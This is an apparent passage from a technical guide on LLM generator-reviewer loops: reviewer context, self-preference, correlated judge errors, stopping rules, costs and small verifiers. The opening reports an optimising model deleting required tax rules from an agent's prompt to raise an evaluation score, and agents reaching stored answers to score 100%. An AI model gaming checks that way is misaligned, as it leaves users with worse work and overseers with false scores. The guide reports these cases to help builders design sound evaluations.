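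A program labelled clauses by searching reviewers' comments for a certain phrase. If it did not find the phrase, it marked the clause as compliant, even when the comment described a violation. In one case, the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction. The agreement was labelled compliant, so the judge counted the report as an error. To correct the supposed error, the optimising model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

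A better judge would not have prevented this, because the judge applied the label correctly. A person has to read a sample of the cases where the agent and the label disagree, starting with those where a proposed change would remove a rule. This takes an hour or two for a small suite, which is little effort compared with running the evaluations. In one cycle on Wahi's hundred-case suite, running the tests used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, writing the change and reviewing it used about 15,000.

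**Access to the answers.** Agents able to reach stored answers scored 100% on a suite where a clean run gave 68.1%.

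## Dividing the work between generator and reviewer, and when to stop

A reviewer needs the source material for whatever it checks. A reviewer of contract summaries, for example, has to receive the whole contract each time, because it can't check a notice period without it. It is less clear whether the reviewer should also see the generator's instructions, reasoning and earlier drafts.

### What the reviewer sees

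*Cross-Context Review* tested four answers to this question. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed a set of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| The output only, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The output and the original prompt, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
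| The whole conversation that produced the output | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

The only firm result is that a second review in the same conversation did worse than a review in a fresh session. The first version of the paper also reported that a fresh session beat a single ordinary self-review. The updated version withdraws that claim because it excludes one run whose records the author could not verify. A fresh session is still a sensible default, since a short prompt takes less computation to process than a long conversation. But none of the four arrangements found even 30% of the errors, which should concern builders more than the differences between the arrangements.

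How a prompt labels a draft can also affect the review. Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each with a role that marks it as coming from the user, a tool, the system that runs the model, or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model treats the same mistake differently under different roles. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, the model also received an exact copy of the statement as a user message, a tool result or an entry in its stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly said the statement was wrong.

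The best label for each setting raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In the other two, no label made a significant difference. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so most of the effect came from the label. Telling one model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its correction rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

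The gains in a working loop are likely to be much smaller than these. Each setting had only 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the statement unprompted. They also copied out the exact wrong statement, which a real pipeline can't do because the location of the error is unknown. The final answers hardly changed, since the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

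One small, easy change is to send the draft to the reviewer as a document from someone else, instead of leaving it in the conversation as the model's own earlier message. The prompt also should not present the draft as reliable. When Chen and colleagues told a model to treat its stored memory as true and not to verify it, the share of false statements it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%.

### The same model or a different one

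A model that reviews its own work may favour it and repeat the mistakes it made while writing. Labelling the draft as someone else's work might reduce the favouritism, but it can't give the reviewer knowledge that the generator lacked.

Researchers call the favouritism self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) traces the evidence to Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and rated them higher, and that stronger recognition went with stronger bias. Some of the measured effect was an artefact, because a model's wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it judges answers to those questions badly whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing models with others of similar ability. The correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics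 problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

A detailed rubric does not remove a judge's bias towards its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this bias as a ratio, where a value above 1 means self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

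Shared mistakes are probably the larger problem for a loop, because even an impartial reviewer will pass an error it would have made itself. An unusually worded renewal clause that misled the generator may well mislead a second copy of the same model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between two judges from the same model family and 0.34 between two from different families. A reviewer from another model family therefore shares fewer of the generator's mistakes, but still many.

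That advantage may shrink. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, so replacing the generator with a close relative does not remove the bias.

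Models labeled "cross-family" can also be more closely related than the label suggests. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts base and post-trained Llama 3 models as different families, although they share the same pretraining.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* compared the two arrangements. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Another copy of the generator then reviewed these solutions, and so did gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

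| | Same model | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

The model rejected more than a third of its own correct answers, whereas self-preference would lead it to accept too much of its own work. The ratio r/f in the break-even condition was about 2.5 when the model reviewed its own work and 29 when the other model reviewed it. The other model also caught fewer errors, partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

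The 12-point gain with the outside reviewer is statistically significant and the 6-point gain with self-review is not, but the difference between the two gains is not significant either. The reviewers also differed in both ability and model family. The experiment is therefore a good reason to test a second model, but weaker evidence that the gain came from using a different family.

A programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) offers anecdotal evidence on the same question in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. The post draws on five weeks of records of changes that Claude had reviewed and that Codex, Grok or Gemini then reviewed again. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug. The 51 reviews covered far fewer than 51 separate changes. The 29 that found serious bugs covered only about ten, and 12 of those 29 were of a single change. Programmers had sometimes added code between the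 two reviews, so some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude looked. The records also include no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

A builder can choose between the two candidate reviewers for a particular task by running both on the labelled drafts used to test the metric and comparing their r/f ratios.

### Scores, criticism and findings

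Most loops ask the reviewer for a score or verdict along with criticism. The program uses the score or verdict to decide whether to continue, and the criticism identifies what the generator should change.

For long outputs, a list of separate findings works better than a general comment. Each finding can name a passage, quote the evidence against it and state how serious it is, and the program can base its verdict on the most serious one. Naming the passage suits what models are good at. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* summarises earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models struggle to locate logical mistakes but reliably correct them once told where they are.

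Longer criticism can lead the generator to change too much. The AI company Imbue (2026) had a model act on the comments of an automated code reviewer. On most tasks the model added tests or made small fixes and broke nothing. When it did break something, a common cause was changing more than the comment called for, which Imbue calls overreach. Imbue then compared full comments of over 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that the extra detail enables overreach. In a contract pipeline, "notice period: summary has 30 days, clause 14.2 has 90" is enough for the generator to make the fix. A page of reasoning about termination rights might prompt it to rewrite the whole section.

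### How many reviewers

Correlated errors also limit what extra reviewers can add. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is as reliable as that of

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

independent judges. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, or 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In about half of those unanimous mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

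The next table applies the formula to the two correlations from *SynthAVE*.

| Number of judges | Effective votes, one family (ρ = 0.53) | Effective votes, different families (ρ = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Three judges from different families are about as useful as 21 from the same family. Even an unlimited number from different families would be less useful than three independent judges. But the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, so a small mixed panel can still help.

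Reviewers can also do different jobs. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses some agents to search for bugs in parallel and others to vote on each finding. The searchers raise the share of errors caught, and the voters remove some of the resulting false alarms. If all the agents are copies of one model, however, the formula also applies to the votes.

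In writing tasks, more reviewers can make the output worse. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, had copies of a small model write science fiction stories of about 300 words, each with its own persona, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer. Each copy wrote a draft, received criticism from the others and revised its story without seeing their revisions. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities.

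Scores were highest with three agents, and adding more lowered all five scores. Li and colleagues suggest that extra agents dilute the useful criticism. Scores for most qualities peaked at the third round, but those for scientific concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth round and then fell.

Nine students rated stories from the same system to test the judge, GPT-4o. Their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.61 to 0.69, and the judge was neither more generous nor stricter than they were. Its score for a single story could still differ from theirs by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The students rated stories from only one configuration, so the evidence for the declines after the fourth round and with a fourth agent comes only from GPT-4o's scores, and readers might not notice them.

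### Who applies the change

The generator usually makes the revision, because it already has the instructions and the draft. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles the problems that reviewers find. The alternatives are a separate model that only makes corrections, or a reviewer that edits the output itself. Letting the reviewer edit saves a model call, but then no other model can reject a bad correction.

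That refusal preserved correct answers in the olympiad experiment. The generator kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections by its own copy, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had changed all 18 answers and made each one wrong, self-review would have lowered accuracy from 52% to 43%. The corruption rate was low because the generator rarely changed its answers, so a generator that revises more readily could substantially lower accuracy when paired with the same reviewer.

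Reluctance also does harm, since the generator kept 9 of the 41 wrong answers that the same reviewer had correctly rejected. It is better for the generator to check each finding before acting on it. paddo has Claude compare every finding from the second model with the code, and Claude discards about one in four as wrong. For contracts, the generator could quote the clause that supports each correction, and the program could reject any correction whose quotation does not appear in the contract. The builder should log declined findings, because if the generator declines nearly everything, the review has almost no effect.

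### When to stop

The common stopping rules fail in different ways.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of rounds | The loop always ends, at a known maximum cost | The limit has nothing to do with quality |
| The score reaches a threshold | Good drafts leave early | A wrong draft may pass by luck on a later attempt |
| The score stops rising | No rounds wasted on a finished draft | Random variation can look like progress or the lack of it |
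| No serious findings remain | Minor complaints can't prolong the loop | The reviewer may call minor faults serious |

The threshold rule becomes more lenient with every round. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong summary 20% of the time, and the generator never manages to repair the error. With a first scoring and three more after revisions, the chance that the summary passes at least once is

```
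1 − (1 − 0.2)^4 = 0.59
```

if each verdict is independent. The same reviewer tends to repeat its verdicts, so the true figure should lie somewhere between 20% and 59%. Either way, a pass in the last round is weaker evidence than a pass in the first.

A loop that stops only when the reviewer has no complaints may never stop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (October 2026) reported that a proposed change to Claude Code had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. With one review and one revision per round, that is over a hundred model calls, and more if several agents took part in each review. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

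Such a loop can keep going without any malfunction, because a reviewer told to find faults will usually find some, even in good work. Suppose a summary contains 30 statements, all correct, and the reviewer wrongly objects to each with a probability of 10%. The chance of a review without objections is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the loop would need about 24 reviews on average to reach one. At 5%, it would need about five. Real reviewers may do worse than this. In *Cross-Context Review*, even the reviewer with the highest precision made about three findings per document that matched no planted error, though some of these may have been genuine faults.

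Revision also creates new material to criticise. paddo describes a change to payment software in which every round of review found more refund bugs. Many were real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes. A reviewer can also criticise code outside the change under review. InfoQ mentions one that spent most of its effort on existing code.

Reviewers that agree on a problem can still keep a loop running by disagreeing about the solution. In *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, the security company Contrast Security describes one of its tests, in which three rounds taking about half an hour did not settle such a disagreement. The company recommends treating failure to converge as a reason to stop. This makes sense, because another round can't resolve a disagreement that depends on a decision nobody has made, such as whether a summary should follow a contract's main text or a conflicting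 appendix.

A builder can combine these rules. The loop ends when no serious finding remains, when a round improves the score by no more than its random variation, or after three rounds. The builder defines "serious" in advance, for example as an error in the notice period, renewal terms or liability cap. An output that reaches the three-round limit goes into a separate queue instead of passing by default. *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, a small tool for reviewing code changes, works partly this way. It escalates after three rounds, and the fixing agent's own comments and changes don't trigger another round.

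Several of these systems limit the loop to three rounds by convention. Li and colleagues compared this limit with others, but on very short stories. A builder who has measured c and γ for each round can set the limit where the gain no longer justifies another round.

The loop then has to choose which version to return. Keeping the last one makes sense when every revision fixes a specific, verified fault and the scores are too noisy to rank the drafts. Keeping the best-scoring one, as the basic procedure does when no version passes, favours versions that scored high by chance. If four versions are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.3 points above their true level. Scoring the chosen version again and recording only the new score removes this bias from the record. When two versions score about the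 same, the earlier one is safer because it has had fewer chances to pick up new errors.

### What one more round costs

One more round needs a revision and a new review for every output that the reviewer sent back. If the reviewer returns a share *q* of *N* outputs and each review uses *k* reviewers, the round takes

```
q · N · (k + 1)
```

model calls. Suppose a company has 5,000 contracts, and 70% of its first drafts are right. Drafting and reviewing them once takes 10,000 calls. With the verifier from the earlier examples, which flags 80% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones, 1,550 go back for revision, and one round with a single reviewer takes 3,100 calls. If each call includes a forty-page contract of about 25,000 tokens, that is roughly 78 million tokens. The generator repairs 600 summaries and spoils 105, so the company pays for about six calls per additional right summary.

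After that round, the reviewer sends back about 650 of the 1,550 revised summaries, and a second round takes about 1,300 calls. The number of calls needed for each additional correct summary depends mainly on how hard the remaining errors are to fix.

| Chance of repairing a flagged error in the second round | Net gain in right summaries | Calls per additional right summary |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the first round | 257 | 5 |
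| 25% | 116 | 11 |
| 5% | 3 | about 450 |

Extra reviewers add more calls than extra rounds in this design, because they read every first draft, not just the rejected ones. Going from one reviewer to three adds 10,000 calls before any revision, more than three times as many as the first round of revision adds.

The overhead varies by task. In the olympiad experiment, one review by the outside model and at most one revision raised average use from 668 to 3,511 tokens per problem, which works out to about 24,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. Li and colleagues estimate that their three-agent method costs about nine times as much as writing a single story.

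## Using a smaller model as the verifier

A review follows every draft and every revision, so in a loop with one reviewer, half of all model calls are reviews. If a small model costs a tenth as much per call as the generator, using it for the reviews cuts the total cost by 45%. However, the small model may have a higher blind-spot rate β, which would let more wrong outputs through undetected.

### When checking is easier than producing

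Some answers, such as those to the logic problems described earlier, are much easier to check than to find. Similarly, if a contract summary gives the notice period as 30 days and cites clause 14.2, the verifier only has to read that clause. A builder can also train a small model for one narrow check, as was done with the small detector mentioned earlier, which outperformed GPT-4o at recognising false claims of success.

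Checking a summary for omissions takes most of the work of writing one. To notice that a summary of a forty-page contract leaves out the renewal clause, a verifier has to read the whole contract and work out what a good summary would contain.

Reasoning problems can be just as demanding to check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, without an answer key. The verifiers tended to solve each problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A model too small to solve a problem may therefore be unreliable at checking another model's solution, unless there is a simpler way to test the answer.

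### How many accepted outputs are wrong

Someone who uses the accepted outputs needs to know what share of them is wrong. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check. The verifier accepts a share β of these, and a share 1 − f of the right ones, where f is the false-alarm rate. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore

```
qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)(1 − f))
```

Suppose 20% of summaries are wrong and the verifier rejects 10% of the right ones. Out of every 1,000 summaries, a verifier with β = 0.42 accepts 84 wrong ones and 720 right ones, so 10.4% of the accepted summaries are wrong. With β = 0.07, it accepts 14 wrong ones and the same 720 right ones, which lowers that share to 1.9%.

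The effect of a verifier is easier to see in odds, the number of wrong outputs for each right one:

```
odds after the check = odds before the check × β / (1 − f)
```

In this example, the verifier with β = 0.42 roughly halves the odds of an error, and the one with β = 0.07 divides them by about 13.

False alarms affect this error rate much less. If the better verifier rejected 40% of correct summaries instead of 10%, the error rate among accepted summaries would rise only from 1.9% to 2.8%. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about verifiers that check reasoning step by step. In their theoretical analysis, the rate of wrong final results depends on how often the verifier accepts an error, while a wrongly rejected step does less harm because the generator can try again.

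That holds only if there is another attempt and that attempt doesn't spoil a right output. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an AI agent that repairs software, with a language model judging its patches. With one attempt per problem, discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw away good patches and nothing replaced them. The best policy used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

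### Why retrying does not lower the error rate

A pipeline can discard each rejected output and draw a new one until something passes. For a single question with a fixed q, each attempt produces an accepted wrong answer, an accepted right answer or a rejection. A rejection only starts the process again. If d is the chance of a rejection, the chance that the final output is wrong is

```
qβ · (1 + d + d² + ...) = qβ / (1 − d)
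```

The chance of an acceptance is 1 − d = qβ + (1 − q)(1 − f), so this is the same formula as before. More attempts raise the chance that some output passes, but not the chance that a passing output is right.

Retrying makes the error rate over a whole batch worse, because easy questions pass early and later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Suppose a batch has 80 easy questions, which the generator gets wrong 5% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it gets wrong 80% of the time. As in the earlier example, 20% of its first answers are wrong and f is 0.10.

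| Error rate among accepted outputs | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.42, first attempt only | 2.4% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| β = 0.42, retrying until all pass | 2.4% | 65.1% | 14.9% |
| β = 0.07, first attempt only | 0.4% | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.07, retrying until all pass | 0.4% | 23.7% | 5.1% |

The error rate for each kind of question stays the same, but answers to hard questions make up a larger share of what passes. Retrying can still be worthwhile. With β = 0.07, it adds about 23 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. With β = 0.42, it adds 13 right answers and between 6 and 7 wrong ones, so a third of the added answers are wrong.

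*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed the ordinary tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether that program was correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

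The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues awarded 1 point for a correct program and deducted points for a wrong one. With a deduction of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the calculation treated attempts as free. With a large enough deduction, the best choice was not to attempt the task at all. The study also found that many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given.

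The human-written tests never rejected a correct program. An LLM judge or model-written tests would also reject some correct programs, so the loop would need more retries to get the same result.

A revision differs from a fresh draw because good criticism lowers q on the next attempt. A builder can check whether the criticism has this effect by comparing the error rates of outputs accepted in the first, second and third rounds.

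Later work found related limits in verifiers that guide the search for an answer instead of only judging the result. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested trained verifiers that chose which lines of reasoning two 7-billion-parameter models should continue. Verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling with few samples but did worse with many, because the verifiers misranked candidates.

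### What a cheap verifier misses

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured β for several pairs of generator and verifier. They gave the verifier only a mathematics problem and the generator's solution, which is no more information than it would have in a live pipeline, and used the known answers only to grade its verdicts. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

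With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on GSM8K, β rose from 0.12 for the smallest generator to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter one. β then levelled off, and the differences among the three largest generators were within the margin of error. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to subtler mistakes, since better generators make fewer obvious ones.

A better generator also makes fewer mistakes, so a rise in β doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through. If f stays the same, an increase in β from 0.12 to 0.55 multiplies the odds of an error among accepted outputs by about 4.6. The user is better off only if the new generator cuts the odds of a wrong draft by more than that factor. If the old generator was wrong 40% of the time, the new one would have to be wrong less than about 13% of the time.

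Two results on programming tasks seem to conflict, but both can hold because the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how often the generator errs as well as on β, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs are wrong more often when they come from weaker models. Iyengar, using the same kind of tests, found that β rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and a strong one 10%, and the tests never reject a correct program. With Iyengar's values of β, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

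If the verifier returns a score and not just pass or fail, changing its pass mark may undo the rise in β. Iyengar used 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) to compare answers from two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the bigger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 still did so. A builder who upgrades the generator should therefore measure β again and reset the pass mark.

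Using a stronger verifier reduced β sharply. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, with the 7-billion-parameter generator, β was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.05 and 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Since 39% of the generator's answers were wrong, at least 21% of the answers GPT-4o-mini accepted must have been wrong, even if it never rejected a correct one. For GPT-4.1, the share was below 4%.

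GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier cancels the saving, because their system sends every rejected answer to an expensive model. But even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39%. The published rates imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 15% of the right answers, or 9 of every 100 answers overall. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the weak generator's errors rather than from wrongful rejections. The 46% also excludes the cost of running the strong verifier on every answer.

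### An error reading that stayed at 3%

Rajput and colleagues also ran a pipeline that replaced each rejected answer with one from a stronger model and then trained the generator on the replacements. The verifier's estimate of the error in the delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error, measured against the answer key, was between 14% and 32%.

The verifier's error estimate was low because most of the delivered answers had already passed the same verifier. Checking them again mainly measures the verifier's consistency. In a version without training, the true error stayed near 13%, so training explains why the error rose but not why the estimate was so far below it. A company has the same problem if it reports a pass rate for its finished contract summaries using the reviewer that approved them.

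The training made the generator worse no matter which stronger model Rajput and colleagues used as the teacher. In the worst runs, the generator got everything wrong, partly because training on unfamiliar examples broke the format of its answers. This is a reason to be cautious about training a small generator on rejected outputs, but it doesn't apply to a loop that only revises them.

The paper's theory is relevant to other systems that learn only from rejected outputs, because they get no direct information about the errors their verifiers accept. In a simulation where training did improve the generator, the true error fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the error measured by the verifier was 4.6%. A loop that revises a prompt can get stuck in the same way. If the reviewer never notices missing renewal clauses, no rejected summary will lead the loop to add an instruction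 about them.

The study tested only models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and only on mathematics problems with a single right answer. The pipeline results come from single training runs, so the exact path from 14% to 32% could differ in another run. The measurements of β required no training, but they are based on small numbers of wrong answers and have wide margins of error. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.66.

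The grading may also have inflated β for the larger generators. The 32-billion-parameter model had 67 answers marked wrong, which is 22% if that test used 300 problems, as the others did. That is a high failure rate on school arithmetic for a model of its size. Exact-match grading may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, in which case the verifier was right to accept them.

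### How difficulty and model strength interact

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on more than 4,400 problems. They used a second grading step to catch right answers in an unexpected form. They found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, its β was 0.32 for answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for answers by Qwen3-32B.

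A verifier with a β of 0.83 accepts 83% of wrong answers, which makes the check almost useless. If 20% of the answers are wrong and the verifier accepts every right one, 17% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

Zhou and colleagues examined solutions from both kinds of generator to find out why. Solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions or other obvious errors. Those from strong generators were more likely to contain an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by steps that were consistent with it. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the last will accept such a solution.

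Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on hard problems than on easy ones, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This fits the finding that verifiers solve the problems themselves, since they get hard ones wrong more often.

The benefit of a stronger verifier also depended on problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured verifiers by averaging the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 0.65, and on hard problems in the other two fields it hardly rose.

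A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier did about as well as GPT-4o on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and on answers from strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in any of these conditions, raising the accuracy of the retained answers by about 10 points at most. On the easiest problems this matters little because there are few errors to catch, so a small verifier is the sensible choice. On the hardest problems, or with a strong generator, both verifiers are inadequate, and the builder needs an outside check rather than a cheaper model.

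The large improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 in Rajput and colleagues' study is consistent with this. Their stronger verifiers could solve most of the problems, and a small model generated the answers. Today's verifiers can solve many problems that were hard for the models in either study, but generators now make subtler errors too. Neither study's rates can therefore replace a measurement on the models in use.

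The results also support the opposite arrangement, a small generator with a strong verifier. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. This is one of the more favourable cases. Over whole sets of problems, the filter mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. A company that can afford only one strong model should test it in both roles before deciding to economise on the verifier.

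### Combining several weak verifiers

Repeating a check that takes little compute may not help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking one output from generating new ones. A majority vote over independent checks of the same output can make a wrong verdict less likely, as long as each check is reliably better than chance. A learned judge does not meet that condition just by giving the same verdict each time, because it may be repeating the same mistake.

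Iyengar worked out when a majority vote lowers or raises the error rate among accepted outputs. The rate rises if voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar tested this on recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges, with each call sent to a randomly chosen judge.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, one call | 50.7% | 93.1% |
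| MATH-500, majority of nine calls | 53.4% | 95.5% |
| GPQA, nine calls compared with one | 25% fewer | 7% more |

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the eight extra calls did not improve accuracy. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those answers more likely to be accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed about wrong answers more often. Making nine calls instead of one raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

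Giving the better verifiers more weight can work better than counting votes equally. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present a system called Weaver that estimates these weights with almost no labelled data. It turns every verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It then works out how accurate the others are from how often they agree. For two verifiers whose errors are independent,

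```
P(both accept) = p · a₁ · a₂ + (1 − p) · β₁ · β₂
```

where p is the share of answers that are right, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of right answers that the two verifiers accept. The left side needs no labels, because the system can count it. A few labelled questions, about 1% of the set, give an estimate of p. With many verifiers there are enough equations of this kind to estimate every a and β, and Weaver uses the results to calculate the chance that each answer is right.

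Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks. They used 33 verifiers, each with at most 72 billion parameters, to choose among the answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

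Only part of this gain came from weighting. With the same verifiers, Weaver beat an unweighted average by 2.4 to 10.1 points. The independence assumption is the weak point, because models from the same family tend to share errors. If several verifiers accept the same wrong answers, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

The gain also may not carry over to other questions. Iyengar reanalysed answers and scores that the Weaver team released. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 but only about 43% on a broad set of GPQA questions, where a single call to a judge gave 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller subset of the same benchmark, but they used a newer version of the generator.

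Running 33 verifiers on every output takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced computation per question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). That is a 97% reduction, but the paper reports 99.97%. The two figures are consistent if the totals include generating the 100 answers and the 99.97% covers verification alone. The small model adds 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers.

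This is the best evidence for a small verifier, but the test was favourable. The small model was trained on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested on the remaining 20%. A contract company would have to train its own version on its own summaries. The task was also to pick the best of 100 answers, whereas a loop usually has to accept or reject a single one, so the company would have to measure β separately.

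A small verifier may also become less accurate once a loop uses it, because its rejections change what it receives next. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on recorded exchanges between the generator and an expert can accept far more errors than one trained on cases that resulted from its own verdicts. In their proof, one wrongful rejection leads the generator to produce a kind of error that rarely occurs in the recorded data. The training data should therefore include revised outputs from the working loop as well as first drafts.

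### Sending unclear cases to a stronger check

A small verifier doesn't have to decide every case. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) studies a policy with two thresholds. The system accepts outputs that the weaker verifier scores above the upper threshold, rejects those it scores below the lower one and sends the rest to a stronger check.

The best thresholds follow from the costs. Let w be the chance that an output is right, according to the cheap verifier, and suppose this estimate is accurate on average. If a strong check costs 1 unit, releasing a wrong output costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, the expected costs are

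```
accept:         A · (1 − w)
reject:         R · w
strong check:   1
```

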